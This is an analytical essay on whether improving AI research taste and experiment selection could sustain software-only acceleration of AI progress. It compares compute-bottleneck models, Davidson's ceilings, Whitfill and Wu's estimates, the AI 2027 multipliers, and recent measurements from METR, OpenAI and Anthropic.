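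Training time sets a further limit. A laboratory that finds better methods must use them to train a new model before that model can select better experiments, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. In the accelerating case, the sixth doubling of efficiency already takes less than three months. Ord shows that if each cycle of the feedback loop takes a fixed time, efficiency cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however much each cycle improves it. The second of the 2026 updates added training runs to the AI Futures Model, and its simulated takeoffs became somewhat slower.

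### Measuring m

Cunningham and colleagues roughly measure AI's total contribution to research using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmark results on one scale. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, research productivity has to double over those 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% per point, for progress to keep its pace. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest that research productivity has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents launched. That corresponds to an m of about 0.6, below the 1 needed to keep pace. The gain per point has been rising, but much of it comes from faster coding, so it is weak evidence about taste.

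TasteVal is closer to what the condition requires, because it compares how much progress different models make with the same experimental compute. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, or four times a year, which gives an m of 1.2. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, which gives an m of 0.25. An m of 1.2 would be enough in every case in the earlier table of how much taste has to improve, while an m of 0.25 would not be enough in any of them.

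Neither value measures m cleanly, because developers may have trained newer models specifically on research tasks. That would raise their scores without showing that more efficient software improves taste in general. A laboratory could control for this by training several models with the same compute and the same share of research tasks, but with training methods from different years, and then giving each model the same experimental budget. m would be the slope of taste against software efficiency, both on logarithmic scales.

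To measure β, the laboratory could instead hold the selector fixed. It would use the same model to search for improvements to training code from several different years, and record how much compute each 10% gain took. The model's training data would have to end before the oldest code was written, or the data would include some of the improvements that came later.

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, which would show how much progress depends on throughput. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomized trials to measure how much research productivity rises when a model becomes more capable. Both experiments would help separate the effect of taste from that of other things that speed up research.

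Measurements of taste would have to be precise to show whether it improves fast enough. Under Lifland's revised estimates, taste improves by about 22% with each doubling of efficiency but would need to improve by 24% to keep pace with the difficulty. After ten doublings, taste would have risen 7.4-fold at the first rate and 8.9-fold at the second. TasteVal's estimate for its best model is far too uncertain to distinguish between the two.

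## How the assumption changes estimates of software-only acceleration

The condition in the last section depends on how fast taste improves relative to how fast ideas get harder to find. Forecasts of software-only acceleration also need to estimate how much AI researchers can speed up progress with a fixed number of chips. That estimate depends heavily on where the forecaster puts experiment selection in the equation.

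### Labor, compute and a ceiling on speed

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. Forecasters of AI research often use one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

pace of progress = (*w* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is compute and *L* is cognitive labor from people and AI together, both set to 1 today. *w* is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is 1, they are fully interchangeable. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes *K*^*w* × *L*^(1 − *w*), which is the form of Greenblatt's equation in the first section. If ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits progress no matter how much there is of the other.

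A negative ρ puts a ceiling on how much labor can speed up progress. As labor grows, *L*^ρ shrinks toward zero, and with compute fixed at 1 the pace approaches *w*^(1/ρ). Tom Davidson calculates this ceiling in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* with equal weights on labor and compute. It is 0.5⁻⁵, or 32 times today's pace, for a ρ of −0.2, and about 6 times for a ρ of −0.4.

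| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

With ten times the labor, the pace is almost the same in every row, so early data on automated research will be of little use for estimating the ceiling.

The ceilings also depend on the equal weights, which Davidson assumes for simplicity. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the weight on compute should equal compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If the other two-thirds is compute, the ceilings fall from 32 to 7.6 and from 5.7 to 2.8. If compute's share were a third, they would rise to 243 and 16.

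### Selection inside or outside the function

Davidson's ceiling applies no matter how many AI researchers a laboratory adds or how intelligent they are. Under this assumption, better experiment selection counts as more labor, so compute limits its effect. Other forecasters multiply the whole function by research taste, so better taste raises the ceiling proportionally.

Suppose a laboratory already has 1,000 times today's labor and its experiment selection improves tenfold. The table shows the resulting pace, compared with today's, if the improvement counts as labor, if it makes compute go ten times as far, or if it multiplies everything.

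| Role of selection | Pace, ρ = −0.2 | Ceiling | Pace, ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10 | 32 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Counts as labor | 15 | 32 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Stretches compute | 60 | 320 | 39 | 57 |
| Multiplies everything | 104 | 320 | 49 | 57 |

If selection counts as labor, the tenfold improvement speeds up progress by about 50% in one case and 10% in the other. If selection multiplies everything, progress is ten times as fast in both cases.

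Stretching compute most closely matches the savings described in earlier sections, since a laboratory that needs fewer experiments per insight gets more insights from the same chips. But the factor has to be the saving in total compute. In the first section's example, a tenfold better hit rate reduced total compute only 1.8-fold when confirmation took a lot of compute, which would raise the ceiling from 32 to 58. When confirmation took little compute, the reduction was 5.5-fold, which would raise the ceiling to 176.

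The two approaches can be consistent if ρ already reflects everything a better mind could do with the same chips. A ceiling of 32 then means that no amount of intelligence, even with perfect experiment selection, could get more than 32 times as much progress from today's compute. Anyone who expects a thousandfold gain from selection alone must then use a ρ of about −0.1 or closer to zero. But a forecaster who takes ρ from studies of ordinary workers has left out most of the effect of better selection and needs to add it separately.

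### The case for a low ceiling

Skeptics of software-only acceleration usually take ρ from the rest of the economy. Davidson quotes an Epoch AI argument based on Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that a bottleneck of that strength would end any software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

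Davidson replies that economists' estimates, which he puts between −1.2 and −0.15, come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. Automated research could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize production around the input they have most of. Fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

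He also objects that the economic data measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment or stopping a hopeless one early. Because of such options, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

In that last step, Davidson reverses the usual inference by deriving ρ from a judgment about how much superintelligent researchers could do with fixed compute. Better-designed experiments are part of the reason he thinks they could do a lot, so his ρ is not an independent check on claims about experiment selection. The objection about the narrow range of the data is stronger, but it only shows that manufacturing estimates are a poor guide, not that the true value of ρ is closer to zero.

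Davidson's most specific reply is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only because experiments use it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and their number stays fixed. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though such experiments became rarer because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

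### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both views on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies respond by sharply increasing compute per employee, that suggests the two inputs can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a σ above 1 means there is no ceiling.

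| What labor combines with | Estimated σ | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | Labor replaces compute easily |
| Number of near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | Extra labor alone achieves almost nothing |

The second estimate is negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero, the lowest possible value. The two estimates differ because experiments became more expensive as frontier models grew, even though compute became cheaper.

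In Whitfill and Wu's model, the conditions for software-only acceleration depend on σ. If σ is above 1, acceleration requires the returns to research, *r*, to exceed 1, which the evidence in the last section makes plausible. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies, and because Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Davidson's point about the past decade also counts against the second estimate. If extra labor achieved nothing without more near-frontier experiments, progress should have slowed as these experiments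 became rarer, unless laboratories also got better at learning from small runs.

Their second model includes that possibility by multiplying the number of near-frontier experiments by a factor *x*, which is 1,000 if a laboratory can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed *x* doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. But if AI steadily improves at extrapolating from small runs, *x* rises and compute limits progress less, even with the same chips. Better selection would have the same effect. So even under the pessimistic estimate, progress could still accelerate if selection improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which is the condition from the last section.

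### Progress that came from larger training runs

Training compute may be a separate bottleneck. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes small-scale tests in which a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two innovations, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data.

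If much of the measured software progress came from scaling up a few old ideas, forecasters have credited researchers with gains that were partly due to larger training runs. Their estimates of *r* would then be too high for a world where the number of chips is fixed. Small screening runs also tend to miss ideas whose benefits grow with scale. However, this argument relies on a long extrapolation, and better training data may explain much of the progress instead.

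The same article also gives a reason to expect more acceleration. It estimates software progress at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, while many estimates of *r* assumed threefold. Its author still leans against a software-only explosion, and gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year. Despite the disagreement about ρ, this falls within the 10 to 40% that Davidson gives for nearly the same outcome.

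### The multipliers in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, takes the outside approach. In the accompanying forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many weeks of algorithmic progress without AI help would equal one week with it. They give this multiplier for four levels of AI capability.

| Level of AI | Multiplier | Added factor | Basis for the added factor |
|---|---|---|---|
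| Superhuman coder | 5 | 5 | Guesses about coding and running experiments |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 5 | Polls and interviews, adjusted by judgment |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 10 | Survey answer about selection, extrapolated |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 8 | Further extrapolation, reduced by judgment |

The factor for superhuman coders deliberately leaves out any improvement in choosing experiments. The largest part of that factor, a guess of 1.5 to 3, comes from giving the most valuable project all the compute for a while. Human coders would leave most of those chips idle between experiments, while AI could have the next experiment ready almost immediately.

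Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods of estimating the acceleration from a superhuman AI researcher, defined as matching the best human but with 30 times the speed and 30 times as many copies. One method multiplied separate guesses for each way such an AI could help, and gave a factor of 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. Two of the guesses were for better research taste, with a factor of 2 to 8 from the quantity of researchers and 1.5 to 5 from their quality. The geometric midpoints of these two ranges multiply to about 11, so the total would be about 38 without them. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the 417 estimate aside because it felt too high.

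Kokotajlo and Lifland based their forecast of a 25-fold speedup on the other two methods, which they considered more reliable. One of these starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said that having a tenth of the compute would cut their speed to a median of 60% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies and extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute, which gave a sevenfold speedup. Without that adjustment, a similar extrapolation would give about 14. They then multiplied the sevenfold speedup by a guess of 3 for the extra copies, by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher, and by a guessed penalty for lack of diversity, which gave 26.

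The remaining method gave 24. It started from the Forethought interviews described in the first section, whose participants expected 30 fast copies of every employee to speed up AI progress about fivefold on average. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert overall progress into software progress, then applied the same factor of 2.5. The agreement between 26 and 24 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since both results use a factor from their own small survey.

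Forethought's interviews also suggest why the first method went wrong. When the interviewees estimated each kind of improvement separately, the factors multiplied to about 14 on average, almost three times their direct answers. Different improvements often save the same compute. For example, stopping a run early saves little if a better selector would never have started it. Forecasters who multiply the savings from selection by the savings from every other improvement risk the same double counting.

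Beyond the level of the best researcher, almost all of the estimated acceleration comes from better experiment selection. Kokotajlo and Lifland recognize that without it, progress would soon run into limits on hardware and waiting time. They squared the survey's factor of 3.25 between median and best researchers, because they define a superintelligent researcher as two such steps above the best human, and this gives the tenfold increase to 250. The same method would have made the final factor about 18, but they reduced it to 8 to allow for diminishing returns. Part of that last step also represents becoming equally good at tasks outside AI research, which would not obviously speed up AI research.

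The table shows what happens to the two final steps if the same improvements count as labor inside a CES function with equal weights.

| Level of AI | Selection outside | Inside, ρ = 0 | Inside, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 79 | 27 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 224 | 29 |

An 80-fold improvement in selection speeds up progress 80-fold, ninefold or by about 15%, depending only on where it enters the formula. If ρ is −0.4, even the first multiplier of 25 is impossible.

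### The Amdahl's-law objection

Steve Newman raises a different objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Amdahl's law holds that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much the whole can. If 1% of the work stays as slow as before, the whole process can become at most 100 times as fast. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates, people would need well over a century to get from superhuman coders to superintelligence without AI help or more compute, and *AI 2027* compresses this into about a year. Newman argues that this requires AI to accelerate nearly every task, including collecting data and designing evaluations.

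Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection, arguing that even an AI that was bad at carrying out experiments could more than double the pace of progress if it chose much better ones. Newman answers that research consists of many different activities, so overall progress isn't simply the product of two factors. He also expects AI to be able to code experiments long before it can choose them well.

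Suppose a project takes 100 rounds of experiments, each with a day of coding and a day of running. If coding becomes instantaneous, the project is twice as fast. If better selection cuts it to ten rounds, the project is ten times as fast, even though each round still takes two days. But selection doesn't shorten work that a laboratory does once per model, such as final training. If developing a model takes nine months of experiments and three months of final training, running a tenth as many experiments makes the whole process about three times as fast, and even perfect selection could make it at most four times as fast.

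In the comments on Newman's essay, Greenblatt replied that the forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as better than people at every research task, and much faster. No task is then left at human speed, so any remaining bottleneck must come from compute. He thought much better research taste and flawless implementation could make experiments over 100 times as useful for the same compute, though he also considered the forecast's multipliers too high. Newman agreed that his argument about Amdahl's law had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of these definitions. His doubt then shifted to how long it would take to build an AI that meets them. If choosing experiments is among the last skills AI acquires, a laboratory could have superhuman AI coders for years without saving much compute.

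*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as many tasks, where those that only people can do hold back the rest. In the model, acceleration requires AI to take over new tasks fast enough and to become more efficient at those it already does. Acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them, which suggests that a shortage of AI labor is more likely to stop the process than a lack of skills such as taste. But the model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments, so it cannot settle how much compute better experiment selection would save.

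### What current measurements capture

AI companies and outside researchers now publish estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, but most of these combine the effect of experiment selection with other effects. For example, Cunningham and colleagues, cited in the previous section, compare a 9% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the 15% per point that self-sustaining acceleration requires. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to meet that requirement.

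The 9% figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, assuming that AI provided no benefit at the start. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Labor is also only one input to research, so with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labor, a fourfold gain in labor raises research output by only about 5% per point.

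The threshold is equally uncertain, since it is based on efficiency and research inputs both tripling each year. If efficiency rises tenfold instead, as Epoch AI guesses, while inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. But inputs may also be growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

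Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work, and their survey figure doesn't separate choosing experiments from coding them. They also mention an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This comparison measures judgment directly, but it doesn't measure how much compute better decisions save.

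In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. This is better evidence than a survey because it measures results. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and its compute was not fixed during the period. Even with fixed compute, a doubling could have several explanations. Four times the labor raises the pace 2.0-fold if ρ is 0, 1.9-fold if it is −0.2 and 1.8-fold if it is −0.4, and selecting experiments twice as well with no extra labor could have the same effect.

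OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Monitoring can save compute by catching failed runs early, but these figures measure how often agents finished the job, not how much compute they saved.

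Kaplan's December 2026 statement for Anthropic is more relevant to training compute. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is evidence against the idea that software progress depends on ever-larger training runs, but it doesn't show whether the progress came from better-chosen experiments or from more of them.

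TasteVal, described earlier, comes closest to isolating selection because people and models get the same experimental compute and coding agent. If its best model's compute multiplier of 2.3 applied to all of a laboratory's research compute, it would raise Davidson's ceilings from 32 to 74 and from 6 to 13. Reaching *AI 2027*'s multiplier of 2,000 would then take at least another 27-fold improvement in selection under the higher ceiling, and more than 150-fold under the lower one.
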